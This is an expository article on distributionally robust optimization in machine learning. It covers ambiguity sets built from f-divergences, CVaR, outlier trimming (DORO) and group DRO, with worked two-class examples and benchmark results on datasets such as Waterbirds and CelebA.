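# Distributionally robust learning: ambiguity sets around the training distribution and the separation of classes

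## Training for a distribution that has not been seen

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a model, or making any other decision, when the probability distribution it will be applied to is uncertain. It considers a set of possible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and selects the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. DRO originated in operations research and statistics. Machine learning researchers adopted it because models often do well on data like their training data but badly on the data they encounter in use.

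### What ordinary training guarantees

Most supervised learning is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, define in the standard way. The training data are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its label, all independent samples from one distribution $P_S$, the source distribution. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The quantity of interest is the expected loss over $P_S$, but nobody knows $P_S$, so ERM takes the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the sample:

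$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The law of large numbers justifies replacing the expectation with the sample average, since for a fixed model the average approaches the expectation as $n$ grows. Learning theory extends this to every model in a class at once, provided the class is not too rich.

In a simple example, two equally common classes lie on a line. Inputs from one class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and inputs from the other follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A classifier here is a threshold, and the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 2. About 2.3% of each class lies on the wrong side of it, more than two standard deviations from the class mean, so the overall error is also about 2.3%. No classifier can do better, because the classes overlap and an input at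 exactly 2 is equally likely to belong to either. On 10,000 new examples from the same two distributions, the measured error will usually fall between 2.0% and 2.6%.

Deployment brings in a second distribution, the target $P_T$. Writing $R_S$ and $R_T$ for a model's expected loss on each,

$$R_T(\theta) = R_S(\theta) + \big[R_T(\theta) - R_S(\theta)\big].$$

More training data improves the estimate of the first term but does not change the bracket, which does not depend on $n$. If the source and target distributions agree, the bracket is zero and the ERM guarantee carries over to the target. Otherwise, the guarantee holds for the source distribution, not the target.

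Much of the theory of learning under shift, from work twenty years ago to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), aims to bound that bracket by some distance between the two distributions. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), Li, Mao and colleagues show that the excess loss of an ERM model on the target is at most $L \cdot W(P_S, P_T)$ plus a remainder that depends on the sample size. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The bound applies only to losses that change gradually, because a plain count of errors jumps from 0 to 1 and has no finite $L$. They also construct a case showing that the linear dependence on the shift cannot be improved.

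### How the target can differ from the source

A joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and distribution shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while $P(Y|X)$, the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but pedestrians keep the same label.

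*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common the labels are while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Suppose a clinic trains a model in summer, when few patients have flu, to recognize flu from symptoms, and keeps using it in January. Flu has the same symptoms then, but far more patients have it.

Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or Y|X shift, is a change in $P(Y|X)$. A bank might fit a model to predict loan defaults using applications from good years. In a recession, the same income and debts go with more defaults, partly because the application form doesn't record the health of the applicant's employer. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says conditional shift is common in tabular data because of such missing variables, whereas computer vision mostly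 has shifts in the inputs because people label images consistently. The paper also notes that under conditional shift, source data may provide little insight into the target.

The two-class example shows how differently these shifts act on a fixed threshold of 2.

| Target distribution | Error at threshold 2 | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Covariate shift: all inputs spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, labels as likely at each point as before | 28% | 28% |
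| Label shift: 90% of examples from the lower class | 2.3% | 1.2% (threshold about 2.55) |
| Conditional shift: both classes move up by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% (threshold 3) |

The covariate shift raises the error the most, and retraining would not help, because the inputs have moved to where the classes are hard to tell apart and 2 is still the best threshold. Under the label shift the error does not change, though a better threshold now exists. The last row is the only one where the error is far above both its original level and the lowest achievable level.

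The categories overlap. Moving both classes up by 1 changes the distribution of inputs as well as the relation of label to input. A label shift also changes $P(Y|X)$. If nine in ten examples come from the lower class, an input at 2 is no longer equally likely to belong to either class. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate and label shift as the most popular assumptions because they are intuitively appealing and computationally manageable, and reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common adaptation tasks. Each is attractive because it holds one factor fixed, but that factor may change in practice.

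### The worst case over a set

If a sample from the target is available, even without labels, one can reweight the training data to resemble it. Often there is none. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from that situation, where the target is unknown before the model meets it. The DRO answer is to write down a set $\mathcal{B}$ of distributions that the target might plausibly be, and to solve

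$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The inner supremum is the worst-case risk of the model $\theta$, which is its highest expected loss on any distribution in the set. The outer minimization picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

The formula can be read as a game. A learner first commits to $\theta$, and an adversary then inspects $\theta$ and picks the distribution in $\mathcal{B}$ under which $\theta$ performs worst. The learner knows this in advance and chooses $\theta$ accordingly. The adversary need not be real; *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls its half of the game "nature's subproblem". This subproblem makes DRO hard to compute because the adversary chooses a whole probability distribution, which in general means choosing infinitely many numbers.

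The game can be solved by hand when the set has only two members. Let $\mathcal{B}$ contain the two-class source distribution and a version in which both classes have moved up by 1. The adversary picks the moved version against a threshold of 2 and the original against a threshold of 3, and the error is 8.0% in both cases. At 2.5 the two distributions give the same error, 3.7%, and any other threshold increases the error on one of them, so DRO returns 2.5. Compared with ERM, the error is 1.4 percentage points higher if nothing changes and 4.3 lower if the shift happens.

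In return, the learner is guaranteed that the chosen model's expected loss on every $Q$ in $\mathcal{B}$ is at most the model's worst-case risk, and no other model has a smaller worst-case risk. Duchi and Namkoong caution that if the actual shift is not the worst one, the formulation does not guarantee that the robust model is better than the ERM model, and in the example without a shift it is worse.

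Everything therefore depends on the set. Most work builds it as a ball,

$$\mathcal{B}_\delta = \{\,Q : D(Q, \hat P_n) \le \delta\,\},$$

where the nominal distribution $\hat P_n$ at the centre is usually the training sample, $D$ is some measure of difference between distributions, and $\delta$ is the radius. With $\delta = 0$ only the sample is left and DRO is ERM. At the other extreme, as Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe, a set containing every distribution on the possible outcomes turns DRO into classical robust optimization, which guards against the single worst outcome and ignores probabilities. For classification that extreme is useless. The adversary could put all its probability on one mislabelled point, and every threshold would have a worst-case error of 100%.

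Between these extremes, the choice of $D$ determines whether the adversary can only reweight training examples, change the mix of known groups, or shift the inputs themselves. The following sections construct each kind of set around the two normal classes and calculate how it affects the 2.3%.

### Sampling error and real change

Papers on DRO use the radius for two different purposes, often without saying which.

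One purpose of an ambiguity set is to guard against errors from a finite sample. The training sample only approximates the source distribution, and a ball around the sample can allow for the difference. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, so the radius should shrink too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on how fast the radius should shrink for the robust estimate to converge to the best model for the source. For balls defined by reweighting the sample, the radius should be of order $\rho/n$, where $\rho$ is a constant and $n$ is the sample size. The robustness is meant to vanish in the limit of infinite data.

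The other purpose is to guard against a change in the distribution between training and use. Collecting more training data does not make this change smaller. According to Duchi and Namkoong, the radius falls as $\rho/n$ when the goal is good performance on the source distribution, and $\rho$ stays fixed when the goal is robustness to shift. The plug-in formula is otherwise identical, which is presumably why the two purposes are easy to confuse.

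Fixed sets and shrinking balls behave very differently when data is plentiful. A fixed set that includes the possibility of both classes moving up by 1 keeps the threshold at 2.5 however many source examples arrive. A shrinking ball excludes that possibility once the sample is large enough, and the threshold then drifts back to 2. If the classes do move, the error at that threshold is 8.0%, even with unlimited source data.

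According to Li and colleagues, most existing generalization bounds for DRO require the radius to vanish as the sample grows, which makes them results about overfitting. They name exceptions, but several of those bound the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set rather than the loss on the one target distribution met in deployment. A theorem with "robust" in its title may therefore give no guarantee for deployment under a shift, and the quickest way to tell is to check how the radius behaves as $n$ goes to infinity.

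A fixed radius is also hard to choose, since it is impossible to tell from the training data how much the distribution will change. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice "not purely a statistical problem"; it depends partly on how much risk the decision maker will accept.

Contamination sounds like a similar problem but calls for nearly the opposite treatment. Here outliers or measurement errors have corrupted the training data, and the target is the clean distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) places contamination first, then sampling, then the shift from training to test. Because contamination happens before the learner decides anything, Blanchet and colleagues argue that the learner can be optimistic and look for the most favourable clean distribution near the sample, which makes the problem a minimum over a minimum. DRO's pessimism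 suits problems that arise after the decision. Applied to contaminated data, it can make the result worse by giving outliers more weight, because outliers have high losses and the worst-case distribution emphasizes high losses.

### From inventories to machine learning

The first DRO problem was about stock. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf considered a seller who must order goods before knowing the demand, and who knows only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Scarf asked for the order that costs least under the worst demand distribution with those two values. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, restate the answer for a unit ordering cost $c$, holding cost $p$ and shortage cost $t$:

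$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{t-c}{p+c}} - \sqrt{\frac{p+c}{t-c}}\right).$$

With their figures of $\mu = 900$, $\sigma = 122$, $c = 1$, $p = 10.10$ and $t = 15.20$, the rule gives an order of 915. A seller who knew that demand was normally distributed would order 919, so guarding against every distribution with that mean and standard deviation lowers the order by only four units. Zhu and colleagues still find Scarf's rule quite pessimistic in general and propose minimizing a form of regret instead.

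Peter Huber studied the worst case in statistics through a problem closer to classification, the test between two hypotheses. For each observation, the classical test takes the ratio of its density under one hypothesis to its density under the other, then multiplies these ratios together. A single ratio that is very large or close to zero can overturn the result. With the two normal classes as hypotheses, a reading $x$ contributes a factor of $e^{4x-8}$, so one stray reading of 10 cancels four readings of exactly 0. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) capped each ratio between two fixed numbers. He proved that for two kinds of neighbourhood around the hypotheses, the capped test is minimax optimal when the true distribution can lie anywhere in either neighbourhood. When the hypotheses are classes, this test is a robust classifier with an ambiguity set around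 each class.

Researchers continued to work on Scarf's kind of problem, including Jitka Dupačová from 1966, but the modern form dates from the 2000s. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, Delage and Ye (2010) dropped the assumption that the mean and covariance are known exactly and derived a confidence region for them from data. They showed that the resulting min-max problem can be solved efficiently for a wide range of cost functions, and applied their method to portfolio selection. Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the spread of the name "distributionally robust optimization" to this paper.

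Very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance, so an ambiguity set defined by moments keeps implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues give this weakness as the reason that from 2013 researchers turned to balls of adjustable size around the observed sample.

That change suited machine learning, where only a sample is available. Ridge regression, the lasso, dropout and AdaBoost were already solutions to DRO problems with suitable ambiguity sets, as Blanchet and colleagues recount. The newer motive for using DRO was uneven performance. Duchi and Namkoong cite speech recognition that is inaccurate for people with minority accents, a failure that good average performance conceals. Hanselle and colleagues apply robust training to reward models, which learn from human preferences and help to align language models. The annotators who supply these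 preferences cover a small part of the possible prompts, and the prompts that users write differ in topic, style and language.

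## Sets that reweight the training data

An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a distribution $Q$ on the $n$ training examples, let $r_i$ be the probability that $Q$ gives example $i$, divided by the $1/n$ that the training sample gives it. The divergence averages a convex function $f$ of these ratios, with $f(1)=0$ so that identical distributions are at distance zero:

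$$D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i).$$

Taking $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Taking $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. The ambiguity set is the ball of all $Q$ with divergence at most $\delta$, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$\sup_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\delta,\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\quad r_i\ge 0,$$

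where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the model's loss on example $i$. The adversary picks $n$ weights that average 1. It can make a hard example count five times and an easy one not at all, but every example keeps its input and its label.

### Why no radius reaches new inputs

Suppose the adversary puts probability $\varepsilon$ on an input whose nominal probability $t$ is much smaller. That input adds $t f(\varepsilon/t)$ to the divergence, which is $\varepsilon\log(\varepsilon/t)$ for KL and roughly $\varepsilon^2/t$ for chi-squared. Both grow without limit as $t$ goes to zero. An input outside the support of the nominal distribution has $t=0$, so putting any probability on it makes the divergence infinite, and no ambiguity set of finite radius allows that. If a vision model's training data contain only daytime images, the adversary can give extra weight to the darkest of them but cannot add nighttime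 images.

The argument holds only if $f$ grows faster than linearly. Kuhn and colleagues list the exceptions, which include total variation distance and the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Placing probability on a new input increases these divergences by a finite amount that doesn't depend on how far the input lies from the data, so the adversary can choose the worst possible input. Papers that use such divergences often require $Q$ to stay on the nominal support, a condition due to Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, which makes the ball a set of reweightings again.

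Allowing only reweightings is a severe restriction around a finite sample. Moving 10,000 inputs by 0.001 each, or drawing 10,000 new examples from the same two normal classes, produces a distribution at infinite KL divergence from the original sample. The ball around the sample does not contain the source distribution either. The method makes sense only because the worst case over reweightings of the sample estimates the worst case over reweightings of the source. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) bounds the error of that estimate for bounded losses. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for the chi-squared ball, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

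### The duals and the training loop

The adversary's problem has $n$ unknowns, but it reduces to one or two. Attach a price $\lambda\ge0$ to the divergence and a multiplier $\mu$ to the condition that the weights average 1. The adversary can then choose each weight separately, which gives the dual that Blanchet and colleagues state for the whole family:

$$\sup_{Q}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \mu}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mu+\frac1n\sum_i \lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\,\{st-f(t)\}.$$

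For KL one can write $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, since the extra terms cancel when the weights average 1. Then $f^*(s)=e^s-1$. Setting the derivative in $\mu$ to zero gives $\mu=\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, and what remains is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big\},\qquad r_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

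The worst-case weights are exponential in the loss. A larger radius means a lower price $\lambda$ and more weight on the highest losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes out of the same formula. Let $f$ be zero for ratios between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, so that the adversary may multiply any example's weight by up to $1/\alpha$ at no cost. Then $f^*(s)=\max(s,0)/\alpha$, the price $\lambda$ drops out, and

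$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\inf_{\mu}\Big\{\mu+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\mu,0)\Big\}.$$

The best $\mu$ is the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceed, and the value is the average loss on that worst fraction. Zhou and Liu also describe the set directly as every distribution that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the nominal one. CVaR therefore bounds the loss on every subpopulation of at least that size, whether or not anyone has identified it.

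Training needs only the weights. By a result known as Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case risk equals the gradient of the weighted average loss with the worst-case weights held fixed. A training loop repeats four steps:

1. Compute the current loss of each example in a batch.
2. Find the worst-case weights. For KL, search for the $\lambda$ at which the weights have divergence $\delta$. For CVaR, sort the losses, give weight $1/\alpha$ to the top fraction $\alpha$ and zero to the rest.
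3. Average the gradients with those weights.
4. Update the parameters and draw the next batch.

The weights take little computation compared with the gradients, but they change at every step because an example loses its extra weight once the model has learned it.

### From 2.3% to 10%

The two normal classes show what the adversary can do to a classifier. Take the source distribution itself as the centre, as if data were unlimited, and count errors with the zero-one loss. The threshold at 2 misclassifies a share $p=2.3\%$ of examples. All errors cost the same, so the adversary gains nothing by telling one error from another, and it needs only two weights, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for correct examples. The worst-case error is $q=p\,r_1$, and the KL constraint becomes

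$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\delta.$$

A radius of 0.074 nats allows a worst-case error of $q=10\%$, with each error counting about 4.4 times and each correct example about 0.92 times. At 1.21 nats the worst-case error is 50%, no better than guessing. At 3.78 nats the adversary can raise the error to 100% by discarding every correct example.

Nothing in the constraint depends on the classifier except $p$. Moving the threshold changes the worst case only by changing the ordinary error:

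| Threshold | Ordinary error | Worst case, KL radius 0.074 | CVaR, α = 0.2275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2.5 | 3.7% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 20.2% | 35.2% |

The best threshold is 2 in every column, the same as under ERM. DRO gave 2.5 when the ambiguity set held only the source and a version with both classes moved up by 1. That moved version lies 0.5 nats from the source, so a KL ball of radius 0.5 contains it, but the best threshold for the ball is still 2. The ball also contains much worse distributions, with a worst-case error of 29% at threshold 2, compared with 8.0% for the moved version.

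The worst-case error depends on the ball's shape as well as its size. The CVaR set that protects every subpopulation making up at least 22.75% of the data gives a worst-case error of 10%. The smallest chi-squared ball that contains all those subpopulations gives 30%, and the smallest such KL ball gives 57%, because both also contain distributions that put more weight on the errors.

For small radii the balls behave much alike. Blanchet and colleagues review the result that the worst-case risk is then close to the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation,

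$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{f''(1)}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

An error indicator has variance $p(1-p)$, which again depends only on $p$. For the KL radius of 0.074, this gives 8.0%, so even this modest radius is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

The example is a case of a general result. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves three theorems about f-divergence balls in classification.

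Theorem 1 shows that, under the zero-one loss, the classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, except that the two can tie at 100%. As above, the proof reduces the adversary's choice to two weights. The adversary can give the worse classifier's errors the same total weight as the better classifier's errors while keeping the ratios closer to 1. It can then use the remaining budget to increase that weight. The same ranking holds on a finite sample, so tuning a model by its worst-case zero-one error on held-out data selects the model with the lowest ordinary error there.

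Theorem 2 covers surrogate losses, because the zero-one loss is hard to train on directly. It assumes that the learner knows the source distribution exactly, that the model can represent any function, and that $f$ is differentiable. The last assumption excludes CVaR. The loss must be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing it yields the most probable label at each input, and it must treat the classes symmetrically. Logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Under these assumptions, the robust solution predicts the most probable label under the source distribution at every input where the worst-case distribution has positive weight.

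Suppose, for contradiction, that the robust classifier predicts the rarer label at some input. With a calibrated loss, this can be optimal only if the adversary has weighted the rarer label so heavily that it has become the more common one. But the classifier's loss is lower on the label it predicts, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving weight back to the other label. This would need no larger radius, because it evens out the weights. The original weighting was therefore not the worst case, which is a contradiction.

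Theorem 3 does not assume an unlimited model or a known distribution. It covers any model with a single real output that is differentiable in the model's parameters, including neural networks. At a stationary point of robust training, the weighted gradients sum to zero, and the weights never decrease as the loss rises. The weights can therefore be absorbed into the loss, which gives a steeper loss whose slope is the old slope multiplied by a factor that grows with the loss. Every stationary point of robust training is thus also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. With the KL ball and $\lambda=1$, for example, the logistic loss becomes the exponential loss, up to a constant. If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper loss is as well, under a mild condition that always holds for KL, so minimizing it still aims at the best classifier for the source.

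Hanselle and colleagues summarize this work as showing that DRO with an unstructured f-divergence set reduces to ERM in classification. That is exact for the zero-one loss, but too strong for a limited model trained on a surrogate. The steeper loss can lead such a model to a different classifier from the one ordinary training finds, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. They trained linear models with cross-entropy on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. The robust model had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, from 15.4% against 15.3% on census data to 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. It had the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, but its worst-case error rate within that radius was higher than ERM's, at about 79% against 73% on the satellite images.

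The result does not carry over to most regression problems, where the training loss is usually the loss that matters in use, so a lower worst-case squared error is a real gain. The same should hold for a classifier whose users need good probabilities and score them by cross-entropy. The proofs also require that the adversary can set each example's weight separately, so they fail when the weights are tied together, as in Hu and colleagues' remedy of giving all members of a known group the same weight. They also do not cover Wasserstein sets, where the adversary moves inputs.

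### Outliers get the most weight

A steeper loss also worsens the sensitivity to outliers. This sensitivity arises because the adversary gives a mislabelled example the same weight as a member of a neglected group with the same loss.

Suppose that, in the two-class example, a logistic model has the correct odds and the KL adversary has $\lambda=2$. An upper-class input at 1, which is a genuine but rare error, gets 7.5 times the weight of a typical upper-class input at 4. An input at 0 wrongly labelled as upper class gets 55 times the weight of that typical input. If 1% of all labels are wrong, about 85% of the hardest 1% of examples are mislabelled, so CVaR with $\alpha=0.01$ would train mostly on label errors.

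In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Their CVaR and chi-squared models were less accurate than ERM, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training, although the training loss fell steadily. They then trained an ERM model and deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, doing this five times in total to remove 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable.

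*Contextures* (2025) objects to this test because a high loss does not prove that an example is an outlier. Deleting hard examples also removes much of what distinguishes DRO from ERM. In a companion experiment, Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This is stronger evidence because the added errors were known to be errors. They hurt ERM slightly and both robust methods badly.

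### Trimming, and the favourable distribution

Their remedy, DORO, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. In each batch it sorts the losses, sets aside the top fraction $\varepsilon$, and applies the usual worst-case weights to the rest. No example is gone for good, because the next pass sorts again. Zhai and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of faces, with blond hair as the label) and on CivilComments (online comments, labelled toxic or not). The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

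| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming helps in all six comparisons, though the chi-squared gain on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Trimming also makes training more stable. On CelebA, it reduces the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

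The CelebA results do not contradict Hu and colleagues, although plain CVaR raises worst-group accuracy by 12 points. It also lowers average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. At the $\alpha$ of 0.1 that worked best for CVaR, the worst-case zero-one error is ten times the ordinary error, up to a maximum of 100%, so it is about 50% for ERM and 100% for the CVaR model. Robust training therefore increased the worst-case error over the ambiguity set it used, even though it did better on the particular groups the researchers cared about. Part of that gain may come from model selection, because they kept whichever model had the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

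The theory of trimming is less encouraging. If the loss has a bounded fourth moment, outliers can raise the robust risk by an amount of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-squared, and Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the two powers are 0.03 and 0.32, so outliers can distort the chi-squared risk much more. A separate bound on the worst group's loss contains the term $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss and $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group. For CelebA, with a smallest group of 0.8% and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the term is about $27\sigma$, which is too large to be useful. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the neural network that best meets its own objective. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*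 aims to address this kind of problem with polynomial-time algorithms that have proven error bounds.

A more radical response to contamination is the optimistic approach, which uses the most favourable distribution in the ball instead of the worst. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) credits this formulation to Jiang and Xie, who argue that it recovers classical tools such as the Huber-skip estimator, which ignores observations whose error exceeds a cutoff. For the KL ball, the change amounts to flipping the sign of $\lambda$. As Hanselle and colleagues write it, the objective $\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ becomes $-\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\lambda}$, and the weights fall exponentially with the loss. The mislabelled input at 0 now gets 1/55 of a typical example's weight. A radius of only 0.023 nats is enough to reduce the weight of the 2.3%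 of errors to zero. DORO combines the two approaches, using the favourable case to decide which examples to set aside and the worst case for the rest.

Both replies treat a high loss as a sign of bad data, while DRO treats it as a sign of a neglected group. Setting aside 1% of CelebA, as Zhai and colleagues did in their stability runs, could remove its entire smallest group if those faces had the highest losses. The loss alone does not distinguish a rare group from errors. Zhai and colleagues chose between models using validation data with group labels, and none of the selection rules they tried without such labels was satisfactory.

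## Sets made of known groups

Group DRO builds the ambiguity set from groups that someone has labelled in advance, so it does not have to tell rare groups from errors by their loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the source distribution as a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$ and let the target be any other mixture of them:

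$$\mathcal B=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, and an average never exceeds its largest term. The adversary can therefore maximize the loss by putting all the weight on the group with the highest expected loss, so the worst-case risk is $\max_g \mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell]$.

The adversary now controls only the $m$ group weights. It cannot single out a few mislabelled examples, because all members of a group gain or lose weight together. But it can still change the weight of a whole group greatly, so a group that makes up 1% of the source may make up all of the target. A KL ball must have a radius of at least $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to contain that distribution. In the two-class example, a radius of 3.78 nats already allowed an error of 100%.

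Tying the weights together within each group also changes the classifier, which the f-divergence balls did not do under the zero-one loss. Suppose the groups are the two normal classes and 90% of the training data comes from the lower one. ERM puts the threshold at about 2.55, which gives an average error of 1.2% but an error of 7.3% on the upper class. Group DRO puts the threshold at 2, where both classes have an error of 2.3%. The average error nearly doubles, but it stays at 2.3% whatever the mix of classes in deployment.

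On the standard benchmarks, a group is a label combined with an attribute that is spuriously correlated with it. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men.

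### Raising the weight of the worst group

The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, all groups being equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the new $q_g$.

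Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 each, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the first draw is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. Its group's weight rises to $0.25\,e^{0.2}=0.305$. Dividing by the new sum of the weights, 1.055, gives 0.289 for this group and 0.237 for each of the others. If the next draw is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, that group's weight rises only from 0.237 to 0.239. If the losses stayed at 2.0 for the hard group and 0.1 for the rest, ten draws from each group would bring the hard group's weight to 0.69. In practice, the hard group's loss falls as the model learns it, and once another group has a higher loss, weight starts to shift to that group.

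For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the lowest possible. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Changing the weights gradually matters for stability, because an earlier algorithm that jumped to the worst group at each step was unstable in some of their runs. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

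A simpler approach is to give every group the same fixed weight. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0. In their experiments, equal weights came within 3.4 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and within 5.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, equal weights gave 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

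### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can bring the loss on every training example, and therefore on every group, close to zero. The ERM solution then already minimizes the worst-group training loss, and reweighting has almost no loss left to reduce. Poor worst-group performance appears only on new examples. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM models classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training, but only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA in testing.

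Their remedy was to stop the network from fitting everything. They either raised the penalty on large parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
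| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularization makes ERM worse here. The regularized network cannot fit every example, and ERM leaves errors in the rare group because that group contributes little to the average loss. Group DRO loses some accuracy on the common groups instead. Its accuracy on the rare group carries over to new examples because the regularized network has not memorized the training examples. The Waterbirds result under standard settings doesn't quite fit this account, since group DRO is 17 points better than ERM although both fit the training data perfectly. The objective seems to have affected which of the many perfect fits training reached.

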